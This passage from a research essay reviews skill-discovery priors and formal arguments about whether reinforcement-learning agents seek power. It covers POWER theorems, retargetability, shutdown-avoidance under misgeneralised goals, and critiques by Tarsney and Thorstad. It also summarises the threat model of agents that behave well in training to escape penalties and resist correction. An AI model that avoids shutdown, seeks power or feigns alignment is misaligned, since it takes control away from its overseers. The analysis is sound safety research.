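Now suppose the top left corner contains a dial with 100 settings, which springs back to zero when the agent leaves. The room still has 25 cells, but it now has 124 states, one for each of the other 24 cells and one for each dial setting. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the goal is in that corner 81% of the time, up from 4%. Ignoring the moves needed to turn the dial, the goal is on average 3.68 moves from the centre and 0.81 from the corner. The best place to wait is now the corner, although people may have no interest in the dial.

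Continuous quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a robot will have to run at an unknown speed between 0 and 4 metres per second. If all speeds are equally likely, half the targets are below 2 metres per second. If all kinetic energies are equally likely, only a quarter are, because energy grows with the square of speed. The first distribution is uniform over speed and the second is uniform over energy, and mathematics alone can't determine which is right.

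The worst-case theorem has a similar weakness, because its divergence depends on which states the description distinguishes. If skills are judged only by their final state, an agent that can turn the dial has 124 distinguishable skills, and their average ends in the dial's corner 81% of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues note that their analysis also applies when the "states" are features from a neural network. The choice of features then helps determine which starting point counts as optimal. POWER similarly depends on the distribution of rewards it averages over.

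For a complicated body, a uniform distribution also includes a huge number of useless tasks. A simulated humanoid with 69 controlled joint angles would have about 6 × 10²⁰ poses even if each angle could take only two values. If every pose had its own random reward, two nearly identical poses could have very different rewards, and the best policy would usually be to reach an arbitrary contorted pose. Someone who wants the humanoid to walk forwards cares about its speed and balance and ignores most details of its pose. An agent could therefore do well on average over random rewards without being able to walk.

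An experiment with simulated robots gives a rough idea of how rare useful behaviour can be. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) sorted short stretches of behaviour into four useful types and an "irrelevant" category. When the program chose stretches at random, only 15% of those from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a one-legged hopper were useful.

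### Learning from recordings of people

One way to focus on likely tasks is to show the agent how people move. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) do this in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* with FB-CPR, which builds on forward-backward representations.

The training recordings are about 29 hours of motion capture from the AMASS collection. They show body positions and orientations but contain no actions or rewards. The program turns each recording into a task vector z by averaging the backward representation B over its states. A discriminator takes a state and z and estimates the probability D that the pair came from a recording rather than the agent. The agent receives an extra reward of log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The policy maximises its usual predicted value, F·z, plus a weighted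 estimate of this extra reward. Because the discriminator's input includes z, the agent learns to match particular recordings as well as human movement in general.

FB-CPR also changes which tasks the agent practises. It takes some task vectors from the recordings and some from states the agent has already reached. It samples the rest uniformly from the sphere of possible vectors, which keeps the training fairly broad. The tasks covered by this uniform sampling still depend on the features that B has learned.

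Tirinzoni and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid on 45 reward functions, 50 target poses and 990 held-out motions. ASE, an earlier zero-shot method, also uses the recordings. The first row shows results for the best agents trained separately for each task.

| Method | Average return on rewards | Success in reaching poses | Success in copying held-out motions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent for each task | 249.7 | 98% | 94% |
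| ASE | 105.7 | 22% | 40% |
| FB-CPR | 151.7 | 48% | 83% |
| Larger FB-CPR | 179.9 | 66% | 84% |

The standard version of FB-CPR earned 61% of the specialists' return on the reward tasks. An idealised planner did better, with a return of 178.5, but took at least 30 minutes per episode, while FB-CPR took about 12 seconds.

The returns may understate how useful FB-CPR is. Fifty people watched clips of FB-CPR and the specialist agents and judged that they succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks. They found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialists more human-like in 4%. A reward for moving forwards does not specify the style of movement, so a specialist can earn a high return by moving in a way that nobody would want.

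When the researchers removed F·z from the policy's objective, the agent did worse on both rewards and motion copying, so the recordings were not the only source of the improvement. The general method seems to work well with the prior, the assumption built into training about which behaviour is likely to matter.

Forward-backward agents without this prior do much worse on the same humanoid. Across eight crawling tasks reported by Jajoo and colleagues, FB-CPR had an average return of 74.9 and the ordinary version 11.3, though the comparison is loose because the FB-CPR scores come from the original study. FB-CPR also scored below 25 on four of the eight tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles with movements on the ground, which are unlike most of the recordings. The agent also can't navigate or handle objects, because it senses only its own body.

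### From simulation to a robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controlled joints. The agent trained in simulation with 40 recordings of several minutes each from the LAFAN1 dataset. The simulation varied the robot's mass and friction and sometimes pushed it. The policy received only a short history of what the real robot could sense, while the networks that evaluated its actions received the full simulated state.

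The designers also added penalties for reaching joint limits, slipping and letting parts of the body collide. These penalties protect the robot, but they also give the agent some instructions about acceptable behaviour before it has a task.

In simulation, Li and colleagues compared BFM-Zero with an idealised version that had full information and trained without the variations. BFM-Zero's average return on 24 reward tasks was 26% lower (221.9 versus 299.3), and its errors were 2.5% larger when copying motions and 11% larger when reaching poses. This comparison measures how much performance was lost by making the agent suitable for a real robot, but it doesn't measure the value of the prior.

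The main tests on the real robot were demonstrations. One model copied dances, held poses, walked in requested directions and raised its arms. The researchers could also adapt its behaviour by searching for a better z, without changing the network's weights. With a 4-kilogram load attached, the robot lost its balance on one leg within five seconds before the search, but stayed up for more than 15 seconds after it.

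The robot also stood up after people pulled it to the ground. Its task was to hold a standing pose, some of its training episodes began with it on the ground, and its rewards encouraged human-like movement. Its recovery is therefore evidence that it can stand up, but little evidence of whether it would do so if its task didn't require it, simply because standing leaves more movements available than lying down.

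Recordings can also affect how an agent interprets a new reward. Li and colleagues compared two sources of the states from which BFM-Zero calculates z. States from the LAFAN1 recordings led to better policies for ordinary tasks that people had recorded, such as walking forwards or sideways, while states from the agent's own experience led to better policies for less common ones, such as rotating, crouching or moving with the body low.

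### Asking people what matters

Recordings show only what people have already done, but a person can also judge behaviour that the agent invents. Hussonnois and colleagues' method, SRSD, starts with rewards for varied skills and exploration. A person then watches short stretches of behaviour and labels each one with a useful category, such as walking or jumping, or as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill's input z specifies a category, and the agent earns more reward when the network assigns its behaviour to that category.

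Earlier work asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. Such comparisons become inefficient as the number of categories grows, because a comparison is informative only if it includes the category in question. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is spread evenly over four useful categories. By the paper's formula, a label gives information about a useful category 50% of the time, and a comparison 11%. With 16 useful categories, the figure for labels is still 50%, but for comparisons it falls to 3%.

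To avoid wasting labels, SRSD uses its current predictions to choose stretches that are likely to be useful. This raised the share of useful labels to more than half for every robot and to 79% for the walker.

Hussonnois and colleagues compared SRSD with an agent without pretraining and with CIC, LSD, ComSD (a related skill method) and HaSD (which uses human preferences). After 2 million steps of pretraining with 1,400 labels and 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, SRSD was more likely than not to beat each of the others on a randomly chosen task. Its advantage over HaSD was less certain before fine-tuning. With only 40 labels and no fine-tuning, SRSD still did better than ComSD.

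However, the main experiments simulated the human labels using the rewards of the later test tasks, so the useful categories were the test tasks. SRSD and HaSD therefore had information about the tasks during pretraining that CIC, LSD and ComSD did not. The comparison shows how much that information helps, but it doesn't test preparation for unknown tasks.

In a smaller test, the researchers labelled 400 stretches of movement themselves, which took about 20 minutes. They disagreed with the simulated labels 30% of the time, partly because they accepted movements that ended just outside a target area. The resulting skills still looked similar. The result is encouraging, but the test used simple movement in two dimensions, and the researchers already knew the task.

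### Usefulness and generality

General objectives are attractive when the task is unknown. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach and colleagues argue that skills learned without prior knowledge of the task can serve many different tasks. A reasonable objection to using recordings and labels is that they narrow what an agent can learn later. An agent that practises only human-like movement may never discover a better way for a robot to move, and one that avoids "irrelevant" behaviour may lack that behaviour when a new task requires it. Hussonnois and colleagues accept that SRSD learns only skills meaningful to people, but they consider this desirable for keeping behaviour aligned with what people want.

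The experiments partly support this objection. FB-CPR is weak at movements on the ground, and Li and colleagues say that BFM-Zero's abilities depend on the motions in its training data. But the alternatives also rely on assumptions. DIAYN's ant and the *Ms. Pacman* agent both had help from designers who assumed that location would matter. Even giving every state equal weight favours whatever the state description divides most finely, as the dial example shows.

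General objectives are easiest to defend in small environments, where an agent can learn something about every state. In a humanoid body, most possible movements are useless, and an agent that ignores this seems likely to spend most of its training on them. A prior about which movements are useful is probably worth having there, as long as the designers don't claim that the agent prepared without any knowledge of its tasks.

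A fair test of how much a prior narrows an agent would use tasks chosen by someone who had not seen the recordings or labels. Li and colleagues came closer to this by testing BFM-Zero on motions and poses from AMASS, which it had not trained on. Its average error in copying 175 new motions was 1.03, compared with 1.08 on the LAFAN1 motions. For ten new poses the error was 1.47, compared with 1.10. They caution that the two sets may differ in difficulty. All of these tests came from recordings of people, so they don't measure how the agent would cope with a useful movement that no human body can make.

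## Whether averaging over rewards favours keeping options open

The centre of the 25-cell room is a good place to wait when every cell is equally likely to be the goal. Some people argue from cases like this that training on many ordinary tasks teaches agents to prefer open positions. The full argument has four steps:

1. From some positions an agent can reach more outcomes than from others, so it can earn more on average when the reward could be anything.
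2. For most reward functions, the best policy therefore passes through such positions.
3. Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Over many tasks, it strengthens moves towards open positions again and again, and rarely strengthens moves that suit a single task.
4. A behaviour that has paid off so often becomes a general tendency, which the agent shows even when its current task gives it no reason to.

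*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power, and that training would reinforce those goals. In its account, an agent that already has such goals behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else, and the reward it earns strengthens those goals. The four-step argument rests on a weaker assumption, since it requires only a habit that earns reward on many tasks.

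Theorems support the claims about positions and optimal policies. The claims about training are harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### A corridor and a hub

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads through a corridor to a single end state, A. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can go to any of three end states, B, C or D. Either route takes two moves, and the agent can't turn back. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever and collects that state's reward at every step. The corridor and the hub give no reward. In each task, the four end states have independent rewards, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

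On average, A is worth 0.5. An agent at the hub can take the best of three rewards, and the expected maximum of n such rewards is n/(n + 1), so the hub is worth 0.75. The hub is also the right choice in three quarters of tasks, because each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a measure of this kind of advantage:

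POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of state s under the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted total into a reward per step, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1. An agent in the hub collects the best of three rewards from the next step onwards, so the hub's POWER is 0.75 at any discount factor, compared with 0.5 for the corridor.

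An action is power-seeking in this sense if it leads to a state with higher POWER than the alternative does. The definition depends only on where the action leads, so an agent can take power-seeking actions without wanting power.

### Counting shuffled rewards

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a way of counting. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say a claim holds for most reward functions if, for every starting function, at least as many shuffled versions support the claim as contradict it. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the four end states. Six of them put the 0.9 on A, and the other 18 put it on an end state beyond the hub. The same method works for whole distributions of rewards.

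Their main proposition about keeping options open compares two actions in the same state. It has two conditions:

- Whatever the agent could do after the narrower action has a counterpart after the wider one. More exactly, swapping some pairs of states must turn every pattern of visits available after the narrower action into one available after the wider action. In the example, swapping the corridor with the hub and A with B does this.
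- The agent can get to the states beyond the two doors only by going through one of those doors at the fork. If a third door also led to B, C and D, going through the hub might not matter.

When both conditions hold, the wider action is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. It also tends to lead to higher POWER, provided the agent can't return to the fork after taking the narrower action. The example includes the corridor to satisfy the copying condition. Without the corridor, the agent could start collecting reward at A one step earlier than at any state beyond the hub, and an impatient agent might choose A for that reason alone.

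Few realistic environments are so symmetrical. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a second result, for agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. Only the states or loops where these agents can end up affect that average. Shutdown is one state that the agent can never leave, so the best policies for most rewards avoid it if the agent could end up in several other places. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who walks into a ghost reaches a single "game over" screen, while a player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of different endings. Most shuffled rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are very different from the game's usual score.

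Higher POWER doesn't always make an action the best choice. In one of the paper's small environments, an agent can choose between a state with a POWER of 3/4 and one with a POWER of 2/3, but moving to the first is optimal for only a third of rewards and is a detour for the rest. Going to the centre of the 25-cell room is likewise a detour for an agent that already knows its goal is in the next corner.

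### POWER and empowerment

Empowerment is also higher at the hub, where a choice among three end states carries 1.58 bits, than in the corridor, where the agent has no choice. But the two measures increase very differently as options are added. The table assumes the same independent, uniform rewards.

| End states within reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
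| 10 | 3.32 bits | 0.91 |
| 100 | 6.64 bits | 0.99 |

Increasing the number of end states from 10 to 100 adds as much empowerment as increasing it from 1 to 10, but adds only 0.08 to POWER. An agent trained on these rewards would have little reason to give anything up for the ninety extra options.

Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, but only one lets the agent choose an intermediate state and a later one independently. They accept that measuring information about the agent's whole path might fix such cases.

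Like long-horizon empowerment, POWER varies little between nearby states when moves are reversible. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the centre and a corner of the room, four moves apart, can differ by at most 0.04, but this limit does not apply to states separated by a one-way door.

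The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, since some choice of ticket would win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows. If two of the hub's exits had a combination lock and the agent didn't know the code, the hub would be worth only 0.5 to it.

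### When the agent learns its task

These results describe the best policy for each reward separately. Whether training on many rewards produces a general preference for the hub depends on what the agent knows when it reaches the fork.

| Policy | Average reward, uniform rewards | Average reward, A favoured in 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the corridor | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always takes the hub and learns the task there | 0.75 | 0.20 |
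| Always takes the hub and never learns the task | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Learns the task at the fork and follows it | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that learns its task at the fork goes to the end state with the highest reward. Its average reward is 0.8, the expected maximum of four rewards. It goes through the hub in 75% of tasks, only because the best end state in those tasks is on the other side, but an observer might conclude that it prefers to keep its options open.

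An agent that always takes the hub earns 0.75 on average. In the tasks where A is best, it gets the second-highest reward, which is on average 0.2 less than A's. Training on these rewards therefore discourages a fixed preference for the hub if the agent can see its task before it chooses, even though most tasks favour the hub.

The result changes if the agent has to choose a door before it learns the task. The hub is then worth 0.75 and the corridor 0.5, so the agent can learn a general preference for the hub from ordinary reward alone. This holds only if the agent learns the task before it leaves the hub. Otherwise it has to pick an exit blindly, and both doors are worth 0.5.

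This preference would count as option-keeping only if the agent carried it over to forks where it already knew its task. The best reason to expect this is that always taking the hub earns 94% as much reward as following each task perfectly, so an agent with limited training might settle for the simpler rule. Uniform rewards also almost never produce an exact tie between A and the best exit from the hub, so training doesn't directly teach the agent what to do in a tie, and a habit from other tasks could determine its choice.

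The last column of the table shows how much the choice between the corridor and the hub depends on the tasks. Each task puts a reward of 1 on one end state and nothing on the others. The reward is at A in 80% of tasks, and the three end states beyond the hub share the remaining 20% equally. An agent that doesn't know its task does much better in the corridor than at the hub. With this kind of reward, the hub is the better choice only if A has the reward in fewer than half of tasks.

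This is consistent with the theorem. Shuffling the distribution moves the 80% share to each end state in turn, and three of the four versions favour the hub, but the agent trains on the fourth. POWER also changes with the distribution, to 0.8 for the corridor and 0.2 for the hub, while empowerment stays the same. To predict what training will reinforce, we therefore need to know which tasks the designers use.

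Two common features of training reduce the benefit of keeping options open. If episodes restart, an agent that gives up an option gets it back in the next episode. If resources don't carry over between environments, saving more than the current environment requires earns no extra reward later.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Trained agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It treats the reward as a setting of the process that produces the agent's choices. Suppose that every setting that sends the agent to A has n altered versions that send it beyond the hub, with no altered version counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead beyond the hub as lead to A. In the example, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D gives n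 = 3, which matches the share of three quarters.

This condition covers many agents that don't value options. An agent that seeks the lowest reward also goes through the hub for three quarters of reward functions. One that picks an end state at random ends up beyond the hub 75% of the time, although one that picks a door at random does so only half the time. In the paper's version of *Pac-Man*, even an agent that is controlled by a dial from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only at 1 counts as retargetable, but one that walks into the ghost at every setting does not. The theorem counts how many settings lead to each set of outcomes, so it can't show that any particular agent has a preference.

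Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget, and so will show stronger tendencies of this kind. This seems plausible, since a useful method should be able to produce agents for many different tasks. But an agent that people can easily direct to A will also give up the hub when its task requires it.

In a forum post about the 2022 paper *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner also criticises his earlier paper on optimal policies for mistakenly treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximise. Reward changes the agent's network during training, but the network may not end up pursuing reward. He still considers the later theorems informative about agents that choose actions to bring about particular results.

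Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, allow for a difference between the training reward and the goal an agent learns. In their example, the video game *CoinRun*, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

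Suppose a trained agent enters a state it has never seen, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. The rewards of unvisited states had no effect on training, so shuffling them produces other goals that fit the training just as well. For any goal that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the rewards of shutdown and any of n other states gives a goal that makes the agent avoid shutdown. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits, it avoids shutdown with a probability of about n/(n + 1), which is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99.

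A state counts towards n if the agent can keep returning to it and its discounted visits add up to more than 1. The threshold is 1 because the agent visits the shutdown state only once. With γ = 0.9, a state counts if the agent can stay there and it is at most 22 moves away. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Negative rewards could reverse the result by giving the agent a reason to stop early.

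The hardest assumption to defend is that every goal that fits is equally likely. The *CoinRun* agent seems to have learned something simple, and most ways of shuffling rewards over unseen states are not simple. Training on many varied tasks could also weaken the result, because it leaves fewer states unvisited and rules out more goals. The agent in the proof avoids shutdown because it can get a higher return elsewhere under its learned goal, which again doesn't require a general preference for keeping options open.

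### How much ignorance can predict

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent makes a finite sequence of choices to maximise expected utility, and that its utility function can be any function over the final outcomes. To represent our ignorance, he draws the utility function at random. The distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules nothing out, except that the agent almost never values every outcome equally.

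In his framework, a position gives an agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. He compares positions in four ways.

| What the more powerful position offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries and more | More likely to choose it |
| All the other's lotteries, with room to change each one in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
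| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| A relabelled copy, with room to change each lottery in every direction | More likely to choose it |

Swapping A with B turns the corridor's only lottery into one of the hub's, so the hub offers a relabelled copy of what the corridor offers. For such cases, Tarsney shows in general only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the hub as the corridor. One of his examples shows why the result can't be stronger. One route gives three outcomes fixed chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the fixed route, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the other. Each preference is equally likely, so the extra choice doesn't make the second route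 more likely to be taken.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions make power useful simply because of what the word means. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but informative. They imply that an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that expands its lotteries in every direction. They also cover survival and free information, since an agent that survives or learns something can usually still do whatever it could have done otherwise.

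He then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. A second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 gets an expected value of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent prefers therefore depends on whether agents tend to be satisfied by many outcomes or only a few, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

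Tarsney concludes that power helps predict behaviour, but only to a limited extent. The prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. In the example, a junction with exits to all four end states would give an agent this power. The junction would be worth 0.8 with uniform rewards, and no reward function would make the hub better than the junction. Where agents must give up a lot to gain power and many compete for it, he expects the theory to predict much less.

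A sceptic can accept all of these proofs and deny that they apply to trained agents, because designers choose the tasks. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals are anything like random. He replies that even a 50% chance that an agent seeks power would be worth worrying about where the possible harm is catastrophic. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty about an agent's goals, but it doesn't show that training on many tasks makes agents seek power.

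### From possible goals to actual behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve its goals and what the agent will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He mainly disputes the claim that AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The claim that agents prefer the hub is far weaker, and he doesn't find it surprising that agents would try to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. Two of his objections also matter for this weaker claim.

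The first concerns how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace A with a hall of 300 end states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. If every end state has its own independent reward, the best one is in the hall 99% of the time, so most rewards now favour the hall over the hub. Thorstad calls such a network Dreamland and offers defenders of the theorems a choice. They can accept that most agents would go there, but then designers could make shutdown attractive by adding harmless states to it. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see the states as much the same, but then counting states reveals little about shutdown either.

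The dial in the corner of the room raised the same problem. A defender can answer that the training tasks determine which differences count. If no task rewards one way of counting sheep over another, the hall is effectively a single end state, and the hub is still best in 75% of tasks. I think this answer works, but it relies on facts about the tasks that the theorems don't provide, rather than on the count of shuffled rewards.

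Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Turner (2022) suggests that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction because most possible goals conflict with ours, but that follows only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those goals. Thorstad compares his own choice between helping an old woman across the street and robbing her. If blackmail and murder were also options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

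Krakovna and Kramar had already given a possible answer in 2023. If training can't distinguish between goals that differ only in unseen states, an agent could easily have learned a different one. Thorstad would presumably reply that capable agents don't acquire their goals for unseen states at random, since he argues that systems with broad training and some grasp of morality generalise much better than the simple agents in the best-known examples of misdirected goals.

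Training on many tasks allows a more direct answer to Thorstad's objection, because the agent pursues many different rewards. It may have to reach B in one episode and A in the next, so the share of tasks that favour the hub describes its actual experience. But if the agent could see its task at every fork, it also learned to skip the hub whenever A gave more reward. The objection is weakest for an agent that often had to choose a door before learning its task, because that agent got more reward by preferring the hub itself.

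## What agents trained on ordinary rewards over many tasks have done

Experiments should be able to detect whether training on many tasks makes agents prefer positions that keep their options open. Several come fairly close to the one-way-door test described earlier, but they differ in their rewards, their measurements, and whether their results concern what agents can do or what they tend to do.

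### Selecting a reward instead of a policy

Selecting reward functions only for success can produce a general drive. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) look for the reward functions that evolution would favour. For each candidate reward, agents learn from it throughout their lives, and the search scores their fitness, a separate measure of success. It keeps the reward that gives the highest average fitness over many environments. The search favoured rewarding an act that was useful across environments, although the act itself didn't count towards fitness.

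Suppose a hundred different rooms hide their goals under closed hatches. Agents that get a small reward for opening hatches would find more goals, so a search like this would probably keep that reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum with no sharp line between them. A reward's place on it depends on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to evolutionary success. Eating would be near one end, and opening hatches further along.

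*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes a program that learns a reward over many agent lifetimes. The learned rewards came to encourage exploration.

These results support part of the four-step argument, because selection for average success favoured behaviour that helps in many environments. But the process selected a reward, and the agents then learned their behaviour from that reward. An agent would learn the same thing from a bonus for opening hatches whether a search found the bonus or a designer wrote it. The experiments therefore don't show what a policy would learn from task rewards alone.

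A policy with a built-in habit of opening hatches might also do well on average, so training could produce the habit directly. That seems plausible if agents can't tell at first where the goal is. But in rooms where the goal is in plain view, opening a hatch wastes moves, and training on the task reward would teach the agent to skip it.

### When exploring costs reward

Meta-reinforcement learning is a more direct test because it trains a policy on the task reward of many environments. The agent plays several episodes in each new environment and remembers the earlier episodes. If its training maximises total reward over all the episodes, it should learn to explore early and then use what it found.

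Norman and Clune (2023) found in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that training on ordinary rewards over many tasks can fail to teach agents to explore, even in very simple environments. In one test, the agent pulls levers 100 times. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5, while the others give different rewards that average zero across environments. The best strategy is to try several levers and then keep pulling the best one. In four of five training runs, RL², a standard meta-learning method, learned to pull only the first lever, for a total reward of 50. Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, averaged 127.7.

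The failure starts because an untrained agent doesn't reliably return to an excellent lever after finding it. Trying unknown levers therefore lowers its reward by 0.5 per pull on average and brings little in return. Training then teaches the agent to stop trying them, so it has no discoveries to practise using. Norman and Clune report that longer training doesn't fix this.

Changing the first lever's reward to zero confirmed the cause. Agents then gave up no reward by exploring, and RL² learned to explore and earned a high total reward.

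A grid world gave similar results. The agent sees only its own coordinates and has to step on hidden locations to learn their rewards. In the version where exploring loses reward at first, the rewards are uniformly distributed between −4 and 2, so the agent loses 1 on average when it tries a new location. One in three locations has a positive reward, averaging 1, so an agent that returns only to those gains about 1/3 per location explored in each later episode. It needs three later episodes to make up for the average loss on a first visit.

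| Method | Levers, first one pays 0.5 | Hidden locations, costly version | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD | not included | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| HyperX | not included | −0.2 | 0.07 |
| Random actions | 5.2 | −5.5 | −0.23 |

In the grid world, RL² and VariBAD rarely moved. In the maze, where 70% of the reward locations are traps, they learned to spin on the spot. HyperX, which adds a bonus for novel states that fades to zero during training, didn't do much better. In the grid world it moved more than the other two, but mostly through places it had already visited.

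First-Explore solves the problem by training two policies, one to earn as much reward as it can in a single episode and one to explore. The exploring policy's training depends only on how well the first policy does afterwards. It includes no term for novelty or control, so task reward alone can produce exploration if the training method doesn't penalize the explorer for its immediate losses. Norman and Clune warn that negative rewards therefore don't discourage the exploring policy from harmful actions. A robot chef trained this way might try recipes that damage the kitchen.

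These experiments measure ability, because exploring helped the agent earn its own reward and an agent that didn't explore was doing its task badly. They still matter for the argument about open positions, which starts from what the best policies do. The best policy explores in both versions of the lever task, but training found it reliably only when exploring carried no penalty.

An agent might fail to learn to keep its options open for the same reason. The hub from the earlier example is worth 0.75 to an agent that can choose the best exit, but only 0.5 to one that chooses blindly. If the corridor reliably gave a reward of 0.6, an untrained agent would get more reward there and might never learn to use the hub.

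### Experimenting in XLand

The broadest experiment with ordinary rewards took place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that generates landscapes and games automatically. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained an agent there on about 700,000 games. The agent's input includes a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is met and 0 otherwise, but it never observes the reward.

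The training differed somewhat from ordinary multitask reward because the program kept choosing new tasks to suit the agent's current level, and its objectives also changed over time. One modification, self reward-play, resembles a game in which one player creates a situation and a second has to undo or reproduce it, which could plausibly teach an agent something about reversing its own actions.

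The trained agent experimented. In one test, it had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes away from each other. The solution is to put the purple cube between the other two. The agent repeatedly pushed the cubes together, looked at them, and rearranged them until it reached a correct arrangement after about 50 seconds. It then stopped moving them.

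In another test, the goal was near a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor. It froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have learned to move things around when it doesn't know what to do.

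In both tests the agent had no reward yet, so trying new arrangements was a sensible way to get some and need not reflect the general drive that the second explanation suggests. Both examples are also single episodes that the researchers picked out as interesting. To show such a drive, the agent would have to keep experimenting after meeting its goal, and in the cube test it stopped.

The agent could apparently tell when it had succeeded. Stooke and colleagues recorded its internal activity over 30,000 episodes and grouped similar patterns together. From the group alone, they could tell whether the agent was in a rewarding state with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The agent had no access to the reward, so it had to work this out from what it saw. The ability to recognise success is clearly useful in almost any task, but it involves no preference for one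 position over another.

The training prepared the agent well for new tasks. The researchers gave it another 100 million steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-made tasks. Its score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum, compared with 9% for an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps. It also learned to lure another player onto a chosen floor, which it had previously failed to do. An agent can therefore learn to adapt quickly without a reward-free phase, provided someone can supply a huge number of suitable tasks. Like most of the pretraining comparisons, this one doesn't count the original training.

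### Paying an agent to keep later tasks possible

Researchers who wanted agents to preserve options have generally added a reward for it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on the shortest path to its goal. The damage matters, they argue, because someone may later ask the robot to put flowers in the vase. They therefore pay the agent for how well it could do possible future tasks:

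r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the best achievable value for that task from state s. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the target. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then, and β sets how much future tasks count. This is close to adding a version of POWER to the reward. If two routes to the goal were equally good for the current task but one had a one-way door, any positive β would make the agent choose the route without the door.

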